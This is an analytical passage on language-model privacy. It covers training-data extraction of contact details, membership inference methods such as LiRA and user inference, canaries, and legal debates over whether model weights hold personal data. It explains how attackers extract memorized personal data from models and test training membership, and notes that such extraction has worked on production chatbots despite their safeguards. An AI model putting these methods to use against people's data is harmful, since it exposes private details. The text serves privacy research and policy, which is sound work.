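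If GPT-J had completed the English phone numbers by copying digits from nearby fax numbers, it should often have managed the same in French. It produced a phone number for about half of the French prompts, but rarely the right one. Most of its 495 correct answers therefore seem to have depended on the exact English wording, as one would expect if it had memorized the text. GPT-J was trained mainly on English, though, so part of the drop may have occurred because it was worse at using French prompts.

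Paraphrasing the English prompts had a similar effect. The models completed only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles as they did with the original wording. This also fits memorization, although a paraphrase may move a useful clue further from the end of the prompt.

Even Luo and colleagues' own results are less clear-cut for GPT-J than for mGPT. GPT-J correctly completed 333 email addresses from the Enron archive. The average overlap was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for those it got wrong. This gap is about half as large as the gap for mGPT, so clues in the prompt may explain less of GPT-J's success.

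Repetition probably explains part of the difference between GPT-J and mGPT. An Enron employee's address can appear in hundreds of emails, while the contact details on an ordinary web page may appear only once or twice. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested models on contact details from the Enron archive and found that extraction increased with repetition in the training data. Wei and colleagues' randomized experiment with invented biographies also leaves little doubt that models can memorize personal details repeated often enough.

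The evidence from fine-tuned models is weaker than it first appears, because many of the names that Szep and colleagues extracted from hospital records were probably guesses. A stricter count, which requires the right name for each passage, supports this conclusion. By that count, Llama 3.1 8B completed 13 names correctly before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards, and Gemma 3 12B completed 51 before and 40 afterwards. Across the seven models, the number rose in two, stayed the same in two and fell in three.

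Fine-tuning made Llama 3.2 1B assign a much higher probability to the names in the records. The model may have memorized the names, or it may have learned where names usually appear in such documents. Measuring the same change for names in similar records held out of training would help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers trained the models only to write follow-up plans, which is an easier task than reproducing the records, and the names appeared only in the input. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce the records could lead to more memorization.

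### When a model doesn't produce the answer

A model that fails to produce Lind's phone number may still have memorized it, and a different prompt may extract it. Cooper and colleagues designed their test to limit false claims of memorization, and it doesn't estimate how much memorization it misses.

Carlini and colleagues found that how much memorized text GPT-2 reproduced depended on the prompt. When prompted with "3.14159", it gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly, but with "pi is 3.14159" it got the first 799 right. They had also found 273 items of memorized web text by prompting GPT-2 with a few words from the web. Those few words did not reliably produce any of the items again, but GPT-2 could reproduce nearly all of them when given all the text that came before the memorized part.

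A failed extraction test can still put an upper limit on the risk from one prompt. If 1,000 independent tries with the same prompt and settings never produce Lind's number, the chance of getting it on any single try is probably below 0.3%. If the chance were higher, more than 95% of such sets of 1,000 tries would produce the number at least once. This limit doesn't apply to other prompts.

A result from one extraction test may not apply to other settings. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu et al., 2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In comparable tests, these models leaked substantially less personal data than ordinary language models. But the same model was generally more likely to reproduce training text word for word when it used more steps. A test with few steps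 could therefore miss memorization that more steps would reveal. The paper also cites studies in which researchers extracted memorized text from production chatbots despite their safeguards.

Nor can a failed test show that Lind's data was absent from training, which is what membership tests try to establish.

This complicates the work of regulators who consider the likelihood of extraction when deciding whether a model contains personal data. An outsider can only report that certain prompts did not work, but the developer can calculate how likely the model is to produce Lind's number in response to each of thousands of prompts, including the text of her staff page, without waiting for the number to appear. These calculations are much better evidence than a handful of failed prompts, although even the developer can't test every prompt.

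## What membership inference shows

Marta Lind might want to know whether a developer trained a model on her gardening posts, even if the model never quotes them. A tester can try to find out from the model's behavior, using a method called membership inference. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, often only slightly, and the tester looks for signs of that increase.

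Sometimes the fact that a person is in the data is itself sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and one of its datasets contained hospital discharge records. Anyone who can show that a person's record is in such a dataset has learned that the person was in hospital. For a model trained on much of the web, membership reveals almost nothing about Lind and matters mainly as evidence of what the developer did with her posts.

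### The membership game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. A challenger draws a training set from a large pool of items, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a random item from the training set or a new item from the same pool. The tester sees the item and can query the model and draw more items from the pool. The tester then says whether the item was in the training set, which a random guess would get right half the time.

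The items in the training set and the items outside it have to come from the same pool. If the training items were all older, a tester could tell the two groups apart by date without using the model.

The simplest strategy uses the model's loss on a text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The tester chooses a cut-off and classifies a text as training data if its loss is below that value. However, some texts, such as a standard birthday greeting, have a low loss whether or not they were in the training data. A post by Lind with a misspelled Latin plant name may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

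Carlini and colleagues tried the loss test on an image classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The test could therefore identify some images that were not in the training data, but could not confidently identify any that were.

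### Comparing a model with reference models

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, takes into account how difficult each item is. The tester trains many reference models on random samples from the pool, so that half of them train on the item in question and half do not. The tester then records each reference model's score for the item and fits one bell curve to the scores of each group. Finally, the tester calculates

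Λ = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out)

Here, s is the tested model's score for the item, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's scores, and p is the height of that group's bell curve at s. The tester answers "in" if Λ exceeds a cut-off, and a higher cut-off produces fewer false positives.

Suppose that reference models trained on one of Lind's posts have an average loss of 2.8 per token on it, and those not trained on it have an average of 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.9, the first group's curve is about 2.7 times as high as the second group's at that point, and this ratio is Λ. The birthday greeting might have a loss of about 1.5 in both groups. If the tested model's loss on it is also 1.5, Λ is 1, which is no evidence either way. The loss test would still have flagged the greeting more readily than Lind's post,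 because the greeting's loss is lower.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, while the loss test detected none. On a small language model trained 20 times on the same Wikipedia text, LiRA detected 1.4% of the training sentences. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely consider LiRA the best test of its kind at very low false-positive rates. It also finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A developer can monitor this ratio without training any reference models.

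The main obstacle for everyone else is the computing power needed to train reference models. Training a CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes, but training a reference model for a commercial chatbot could take as much computing power as training the chatbot itself. A less demanding version of LiRA uses only reference models trained without the item and measures how unusual the tested model's score would be among theirs. The tester can reuse these models for new items, but still has to train dozens of them.

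### Why false positives matter more than AUC

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. AUC has a similar weakness because it covers every cut-off, including those that wrongly flag more than half of the items outside the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

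Suppose a tester has 10,000 texts, 1,000 of which were in the training data, and uses a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test correctly flags 50 of those 1,000 texts and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. A flagged text therefore has only a 36% chance (50 out of 140) of having been in the training data.

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

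In the example, the odds that a text was in the training data are 1 to 9 before the test. A flag multiplies them by 5, which gives 5 to 9, or a 36% chance. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, a flag would multiply the odds by 50 and the chance would be 85%. If only 1% of the texts were in the data, a flag from the original test would mean a chance of about 5%. An outsider usually knows neither the false-positive rate for a commercial model nor the share of candidates in its training data.

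### Results on language models

Early membership inference tests on large language models performed poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran existing tests on items from the training and test portions of The Pile, a public text collection. The tests often did little better than guessing. The study drew both groups from the same pool, as the membership inference game requires, though critics objected that it deliberately minimized the differences between them. The eight tests that Luo and colleagues ran on texts containing email addresses also performed near chance.

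Other studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them separated the two groups by the model's training cutoff date. They compared, for example, Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later. An article that mentions an event in February 2023 can't have been in the training data of a model from 2022, so a tester can rule it out without using the model. Meeus and colleagues found that a program that only counts words could separate the groups in such benchmarks almost perfectly. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes most apparent successes to such shortcuts.

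These results left open whether the tests were too weak or language models retain too little about most texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA on a much larger scale to find out. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. For each experiment, they trained every reference model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts. Most experiments used 128 reference models, and doubling a comparable set barely improved the results.

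When the researchers trained models in a typical way, with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. This is better than guessing, but LiRA did not consistently do better on larger models. Its AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters and almost at chance for the models with 489 million and 1 billion.

Repetition made membership easier to detect. With the total amount of training held constant, a 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over all the texts and 0.74 after two passes over half of them. Ten passes raised the AUC of a larger model from 0.57 to 0.80. A text that many websites have copied may therefore be easier to detect than one that appears once.

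These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to commercial ones. With the training set held constant, membership inference worked better on larger models. But developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model fell once its training set grew beyond about a million texts. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger for a model released in 2026. An outsider who can't afford to train reference models would probably get worse results than LiRA does on any model.

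Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 copies of a model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the order of the texts. The AUC stayed close to 0.75 across all the copies, but the results for individual texts varied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the researchers could not distinguish the test's results from coin flips for about 18% of the training texts, because the test flagged each of them in about half of the copies. With a looser definition of instability, the share was about 40%.

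The researchers argue that even a correct flag for such a text is not reliable knowledge, because a different training order could have reversed it. This standard may be too strict. Only about 0.03% of the texts outside the training data had such unstable results, so a flag still makes membership more likely. For Lind, the instability matters more if the test does not flag her post, because the model may have trained on it in an order that happened to leave too little trace for the test to detect.

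### Using membership scores to check extracted text

Someone who extracts text from a model often gets several possible answers and has to decide which is real. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested whether membership scores help. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages that appeared only once in its training data, and had it generate 20 continuations per passage. They then ranked the continuations using 11 scores.

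Choosing the continuation the model rated most probable was right 50.8% of the time. The best membership score was right 51.0% of the time, and several did worse. The advantage was just as small for other models, including one with 6 billion parameters.

Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the top-ranked continuation. The best score compares the probability of a continuation with and without the preceding text. It separated correct continuations from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for plain probability. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 41% of the correct continuations, while plain probability identified 37%.

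These AUCs are much higher than those in Hayes and colleagues' study, but the task is easier. The tester only has to distinguish real training text from the model's mistakes, not from other human-written text. The passages also came from a benchmark whose creators chose text that is relatively easy to extract.

Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on emails from the Enron archive. One of them, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, correctly completed 45% of the phone numbers that appeared in one training example and 94% of those that appeared in five. Clues in the emails may explain some of the correct answers, but they can't easily explain why accuracy rose with repetition. The model's probabilities separated right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.91. Someone trying to extract a phone number from a fine-tuned model might therefore not have to call every candidate, if they can see the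 model's probabilities.

### From single texts to people

Lind probably cares less about any one post than about whether the developer used her posts at all. A test of this question can combine evidence from everything she wrote. *Privacy in Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, reports that an early method by Song and Shmatikov needed very few queries to detect whether a particular user's texts were in a model's training data. But Song and Shmatikov tested much smaller language models of an older type, and results on such models do not carry over reliably to current ones.

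Membership inference works better when it combines many texts, because random variation partly cancels out. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 for a single post, and its scores for posts inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would detect 1.6% of the posts that were in the data. If the tester averages the scores of 100 posts by one person, the average difference between the two groups stays the same, but the random variation shrinks to a tenth. The AUC rises to 0.90 and the true-positive rate to 29%. With 300 posts, the AUC is 0.99 and the true-positive rate is 77%.

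This example assumes that the posts' scores vary independently and that the training data contained either all of the posts or none. Neither assumption is fully realistic, because Lind's posts resemble one another and a crawler may have copied only some of them. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic differences. If Lind wrote her posts fifteen years ago and the comparison posts are from last year, a larger sample only makes the result look more certain, even though it may come from the dates.

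In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to fine-tuning. The tester takes several texts by one person, compares each text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under a model not trained on that person's texts, and averages the results. The texts don't have to be in the fine-tuning data, because training on some of a person's writing can also make their other writing more predictable. The test sometimes worked almost perfectly, and it worked best on people whose writing was unusual or made up a large share of the data. Lind's posts would be a tiny share of a web-scale pretraining set, so we can infer little from these results about her chances of detecting them there.

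*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test for faces. The researchers gave CLIP several photographs of a person and a long list of possible names. If CLIP matched the photographs to the right name often enough, they concluded that its training data included that person. The photographs could again be different from those in the training data. A match is good evidence that the model has learned to connect a name with a face. But a tester also has to check how often CLIP picks the right name for people who were not in the data, because a face's apparent gender and ethnicity can rule out many names. If Lind's photographs appeared in the data without her name, this test would probably miss them.

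### Can a membership test prove training use?

Someone who accuses a developer of using their data has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot show this for a commercial model. The relevant false-positive rate is how often the test would flag Lind's post if the developer trained the same model without it. Measuring this directly would require the rest of the training data, the exact training procedure and enough money to train the model again.

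A developer testing its own model has an advantage over an outsider because it knows which items were in the training data. It can measure the test's errors or search the data for Lind's name. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes such internal audits from disputes in which a developer wants to refute an outsider's claim.

The usual substitute is to measure the false-positive rate on other texts that the model cannot have seen, but that rate may not apply to Lind's post. For example, her post might quote an old proverb, and half of all comparable models trained without the post would still assign it a low loss. A test based on low loss would then have a 50% false-positive rate for her post, even if it flagged none of the comparison texts.

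If the comparison texts are newer than the texts being tested, the difference in dates adds another error. A tester can reduce it by comparing texts from just before and just after the date when the training data ended. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers from the months around February 2023, the cut-off date of the open model OpenLLaMA. But this only works for texts from a short period, so it would not help with Lind's old posts. The stated cut-off date may also be inaccurate, or the developer may have collected a particular website a year before it, in which case none of the papers being tested would be in the data.

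Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never published. The final version may be easier to predict just because it is better written. Publication can also affect other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because the name would appear in the reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites it trained on. To measure the false-positive rate correctly, someone would have to replace the name in all of those texts and train the model again.

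Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests also frequently flag texts that merely resemble a training item. They concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar items but not which one was in the data, and they describe how a developer could use this in court to discredit an auditor's evidence. If a test flags Lind's post because the model trained on a copy from another website, this weakness matters less, since the model still trained on her words. If the model trained only on another gardener's post about the same tomato disease, the accusation that it trained on hers is false.

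Zhang and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that avoid these problems. The first is a canary, a random string that someone adds to a text before publishing it. Suppose Lind picks one of 1,000 codes at random and hides it on her web page. After the model is trained, she checks the probability it assigns to each of the 1,000 codes. The 999 unused codes serve as controls, as in the matched comparison by Cooper and colleagues. If she counts the result as evidence only when her code ranks in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, provided the code did not influence any other text. The test requires no retraining because Lind, rather than the developer, supplies the randomness.

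The second is a watermark. A program that generates or rewrites a text slightly favors words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and a model trained on enough such text learns to favor them too. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers could detect this when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. That could help a company that suspects a competitor of fine-tuning a model on its texts, but one person's writing makes up far less than 5% of the web. A canary on a single page may also leave too little trace to detect. Both methods must be in place before the developer collects the data, so neither can help with posts Lind wrote fifteen years ago.

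The third kind of evidence is extraction. If a model reproduces a long and unusual passage from a short prompt that doesn't contain it, chance is not a plausible explanation. Comparison with well-matched controls, where they exist, can make this argument more precise.

The argument against membership tests is strongest when someone needs proof that a model was trained on one particular text. A carefully matched test on hundreds of Lind's posts could still justify asking the developer to search its training data, but if the developer refused, the test could not establish whether the posts were there.

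### Membership and reproduction can come apart

A model can train on a text, and even retain a detectable trace of it, without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tested a model with 140 million parameters. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were in the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of the 1,000 texts and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.0067, and most were below 10⁻⁴³. They found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it. Larger models memorize more, but a successful membership test on Lind's staff page would still not show that anyone could get her phone number from the model.

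A model can also reproduce information without having trained on its original source. It may know the plot of a novel from reviews, work out Lind's email address from her employer's usual format, or draw her face from a photograph that a user uploads. If a developer removes her staff page from the training data and the new model still gives her correct email address, the removal may have worked, but a stranger can still use the address to write to her.

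## The public or private test and its limits

A developer has to decide how a model should respond when someone asks for Marta Lind's phone number, whether or not the model trained on her staff page. The simplest rule is the public/private test, which allows a model to reproduce information about a person if it is already publicly accessible and otherwise requires the model to refuse. The model could give out Lind's office number, which is on the university's website, but not her medical records.

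An assistant with live search can apply the rule fairly easily, because it can check whether a page is still online. A model that answers from its weights can't check, so it may repeat a phone number from a page that a university took down years ago. It also usually can't identify whether the number came from a staff directory or a leaked customer database. A developer who adopts the test therefore has to decide whether "public" means accessible now or accessible when the model was trained. A sensible version of the test would also exclude leaked data, even though anyone can find some of it online.

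### The case for the test

The test depends on one factual question, so two people who apply it will usually agree, and users can predict what a model will refuse. The model doesn't have to guess why someone is asking.

The test also protects work that involves discussing people without their permission. A reporter may want a list of a senator's donors, a historian may be writing about a general whose children are still alive, and a critic has to quote the novel she is criticizing. The senator, the children and the novelist might all prefer that the model refuse, but letting people veto what a model reveals about them would most benefit those with the most to hide.

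Refusing may also protect nobody. If Lind's office number is the first result in a web search, a refusal delays a determined stranger by a few seconds and inconveniences every student who needs the registry.

Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* cites a review of 132 research articles that used social media posts and blogs. Two thirds of the articles did not discuss ethics. Most of the researchers who justified using the posts considered it enough that the posts were public.

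But a refusal is pointless only if the information is about as easy to get elsewhere. That is true of Lind's office number, but not of everything public about her.

### Scattered facts and obscure records

Suppose Lind lives in a region with 500,000 adults. In posts under a nickname, she reveals her town, where one in 50 of those adults lives, and her decade of birth, which she shares with one in six. She also mentions that she works at the university and keeps bees, each true of one adult in 40. No single fact identifies her, but if the four are independent, only about one adult in the region fits them all (500,000 / 50 / 6 / 40 / 40). Every fact is public, so the test would allow a model to combine them and name her.

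Defenders of the test can reply that biographers and investigative reporters combine public facts for a living. A rule against combining facts would stop a reporter from matching a minister's land purchases with planning decisions. Defenders could amend the test so that a compiled profile counts as public only if someone has already published it, but that would also rule out the reporter's match, which nobody has published. Protecting this kind of journalism was one of the best reasons for having the test.

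The US Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for any summary it had of Charles Medico's criminal record. A state crime commission had linked his family's company to organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. Much of the information in such summaries was already public somewhere, so the journalist and the press group argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

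The Court ruled against them, citing a "vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The term "practical obscurity" comes from this ruling.

The ruling interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not bind AI developers. It also shows that protecting obscurity can obstruct journalism, since the requesters who lost were journalists investigating possible corruption. The Court held that a requester's purpose is irrelevant under the Act, so it could not order the summary released to reporters but withheld from a curious neighbor.

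The EU's Court of Justice adopted a more limited solution in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González objected that searching his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. The court held that people can have a search engine remove such links from the results for their name, even if the original page is lawful and stays online. It reasoned that a search by name gives anyone a structured overview of a person that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. A chatbot that writes a profile of Lind does even more of the assembling than a search engine does.

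One reply is that obscurity never protected people fairly, because anyone who could afford a private investigator could overcome it. Another is that a user refused by one chatbot can try another. This is a real problem for a developer acting alone, but refusal can still help. Few people with a passing grudge would spend days reading Lind's fifteen years of gardening posts, but many more might type a single question. Refusal protects Lind most when the model would otherwise spare the user that reading.

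### What other people post, and why someone asks

The test treats photographs of Lind that her friend posted the same as photographs she posted herself. In 2025, Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult European users, who could object. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), an objection does not cover photographs of the user on other people's accounts. The user can only ask those people to object or delete the photographs.

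If information counted as public only when the person it concerns had published it, an abusive employer could stop a model from discussing what former employees have written about him. This is a good reason to let models discuss accounts of someone's conduct, but a weaker reason to let them reproduce a friend's holiday snapshots. The public/private test can't distinguish between the two.

The test also doesn't account for what someone wants to do with the information. Orrù describes Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted Twitter users when accounts they chose to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. Its developers meant it to help worried friends, but a bully could have received the same alerts. Samaritans, the charity behind the app, withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. Twitter users had made their posts public, but not the conclusion that they might be suicidal, and it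 is unclear whether the test covers such inferences. Orrù also mentions Clearview AI and PimEyes, which collected publicly available portraits so customers could search for people by face. Agreeing to have a portrait on a company website does not mean agreeing to be identified by strangers on the street.

Defenders can answer that a model cannot verify anyone's purpose, since a stalker can claim to be an old friend and an honest user may phrase a harmless question badly. Librarians don't ask readers why they want the phone book. This is a strong argument against making users explain themselves, but a weaker one for ignoring what they have already revealed. A user who writes that Lind has blocked him and that he wants to surprise her after work has stated his purpose.

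### Two kinds of law

US state privacy laws largely follow the public/private test, while European law does not. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data. The exclusion covers government records, as well as information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public through widely distributed media. It also covers information that people make public themselves or share with someone who makes it public, unless they restricted it to a specific audience. The statute gives Lind no right to have a company delete information covered by the exclusion.

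The friend's photographs would probably count as publicly available in Virginia. They might not in Colorado, where the definition covers only government records and information that a company reasonably believes the person made public. California does not treat biometric information as publicly available if a business collects it without the person's knowledge, so a company could be free to use a portrait but not to build a face recognition profile from it. Other laws, such as those on likeness, can still apply to public material.

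The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, public or not. Even processing public Facebook posts requires a legal basis, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires a lawful and specific aim and no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people whose data they use must also not outweigh the developers' interest.

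In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators coordinate, explains how to weigh these interests. Public availability is one factor in whether people could reasonably expect a use of their data. Others are the website's privacy settings, any relationship between the person and the developer, and whether the person knows the data is online. By these criteria, Lind could hardly have expected an AI company to train on posts she wrote for a gardening forum fifteen years ago.

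The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions, but makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB points out that public access alone does not meet this condition. When a German consumer organization tried to stop Meta's training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled in May 2025 that users meet the condition when they share such data in a public profile or comment. For sensitive data posted by others, the court relied on *Google Spain*, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025).

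In expedited proceedings, the court refused to stop the training. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, in *AI hot mess*, criticizes the court for giving too much weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. In August 2025, another German court dismissed a similar application because the matter was not urgent enough. Neither ruling settles whether the training was lawful.

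EU governments now want to make such training easier. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed on its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other laws. A new article would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this basis, but its use has been legally contested. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that the change creates "massive loopholes". The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

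Developers on both sides of the Atlantic train models on public posts. In Europe, they must justify this and give people a way to object, and they would still need a legitimate interest under the Council's proposal.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain Lind's personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and she could ask its developer to delete the data from it. If the weights don't contain her data, her rights cover only the training data and the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model.

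Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the second view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The discussion paper gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which a model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is about anyone, and the model stores only numbers that describe how fragments tend to follow one another. The commissioner concluded that a model therefore stores no personal data, and that a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

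The commissioner also argued that extracting data from a model does not prove that the model stores it. A model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and checking the results requires access to that data. Extraction attacks may also take too much effort to count under EU law, and they may be illegal.

The comparison by Luo and colleagues supports the point about coincidence, since it suggests that models guessed most of the contact details they appeared to have memorized. The argument about tokens is much weaker. A model that assigns a high probability to exactly the right digits after Lind's name contains information about her, even though no single digit does. By Hamburg's reasoning, a printed phone book would contain no personal data because it consists of letters and digits. PPC Land reported a similar objection from researchers, who said that the format of information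 is irrelevant to whether it is personal data. Some checks also don't require the training data. Lind can tell whether a model has given her correct phone number because she knows it herself.

The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous, because it exists to reproduce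 that person's data.

The EDPB does not attach a number to "insignificant", and the likelihood depends on how many people ask. Suppose a question about a person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing their private phone number. The chance that at least one person gets the number is about 0.01% if ten people ask about Lind and 63% if 100,000 people ask about an actor. The test also depends on what people can realistically obtain, so memorized text that a model would practically never output should not count against the model.

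A large model trained on the web will probably fail the EDPB's test, because it fails if someone can extract even one person's details with reasonable effort. The model may still contain nothing about Lind. The law firm VISCHER takes a position between Hamburg's and the view that models are full of personal data. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorized, and that a suitable prompt gives access to them. This view fits the extraction evidence best, and under it Lind's right to deletion would depend on whether the model had memorized something about her.

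Hamburg has since given up its position. Two people who attended the Cologne hearing in May 2025, one of them on the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the commissioner dropped it there. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion replaces the 2024 theses. But the authority still focuses on safeguards in the system around a model. It approved LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's public administration, partly because a list of blocked names lets the system comply with objections and deletion requests without changing the model.

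Germany's federal regulator received 30 usable responses to a consultation in 2025, more than half of them from business. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that a sixth of respondents considered language models always anonymous, a sixth considered them never anonymous, and the rest wanted to decide case by case.

Two lines of court rulings since then differ somewhat. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for one organization but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. An article on Mondaq suggests the ruling could help AI developers who receive large datasets from others. It might also help a company that runs someone else's model, but less so if a user can get Lind's number just by typing her name.

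German copyright rulings, by contrast, undermine the argument that a model stores only statistics. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which manages music rights. The court treated song lyrics memorized in a model as copies under copyright law, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, it compared the model to an MP3 file, which also doesn't preserve a song exactly. GEMA largely won a similar case against the music generator Suno in July 2026, but neither judgment is final. Copyright law also defines a copy differently from how the GDPR defines personal data, so data protection courts don't have to follow these rulings.

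The Digital Omnibus may not resolve the question either. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. That would leave regulators to assess models case by case.

### Two requests for the same fact

Even if courts decided that a model's weights contained nothing about Lind, an assistant with live search could read her staff page and repeat what it found, so its developer would still have to decide when it should do so.

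Suppose the page lists Lind's office hours. A student tells the assistant that the registry has lost his exam results and asks when he can find her at her desk. Another man writes that she has blocked him everywhere and asks the same question. The hours are public, so under the public/private test the assistant would give them to both men. A better standard would let the assistant help the student and refuse the other man, based on what each has said about himself and his reasons. It would also have to let the assistant help a reporter whose subject would rather not be found. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt at such a standard.

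## Contextual integrity and how it judges a flow of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain why people object when someone collects information about them that is already public. One of her early examples is a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It would have listed the names, addresses, marital status, incomes and likely purchases of about 120 million Americans. The companies canceled it after about 30,000 people wrote to protest, but their executives insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy.

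Some philosophers would have agreed with the executives. William Parent argued that information documented in a public place, such as a newspaper, cannot be private, a view close to the public/private test. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, replied that a theory so far from what people ordinarily mean by privacy is unhelpful. But she accepted that public anger alone doesn't prove a moral wrong, so she still had to explain what the anger was about.

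She explains that people share information with a particular situation in mind. They tell doctors about their symptoms and banks about their debts, and they expect an employer to ask about their education but not their marital status. Contextual integrity is intact when the flow of information follows these expectations, or norms. The norms cover ordinary facts as well as intimate ones, which is why customers resented Radio Shack clerks asking for their name and address during a cash purchase. Disclosing ordinary facts can also be dangerous. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through driver records, and Congress later restricted the sale of those records.

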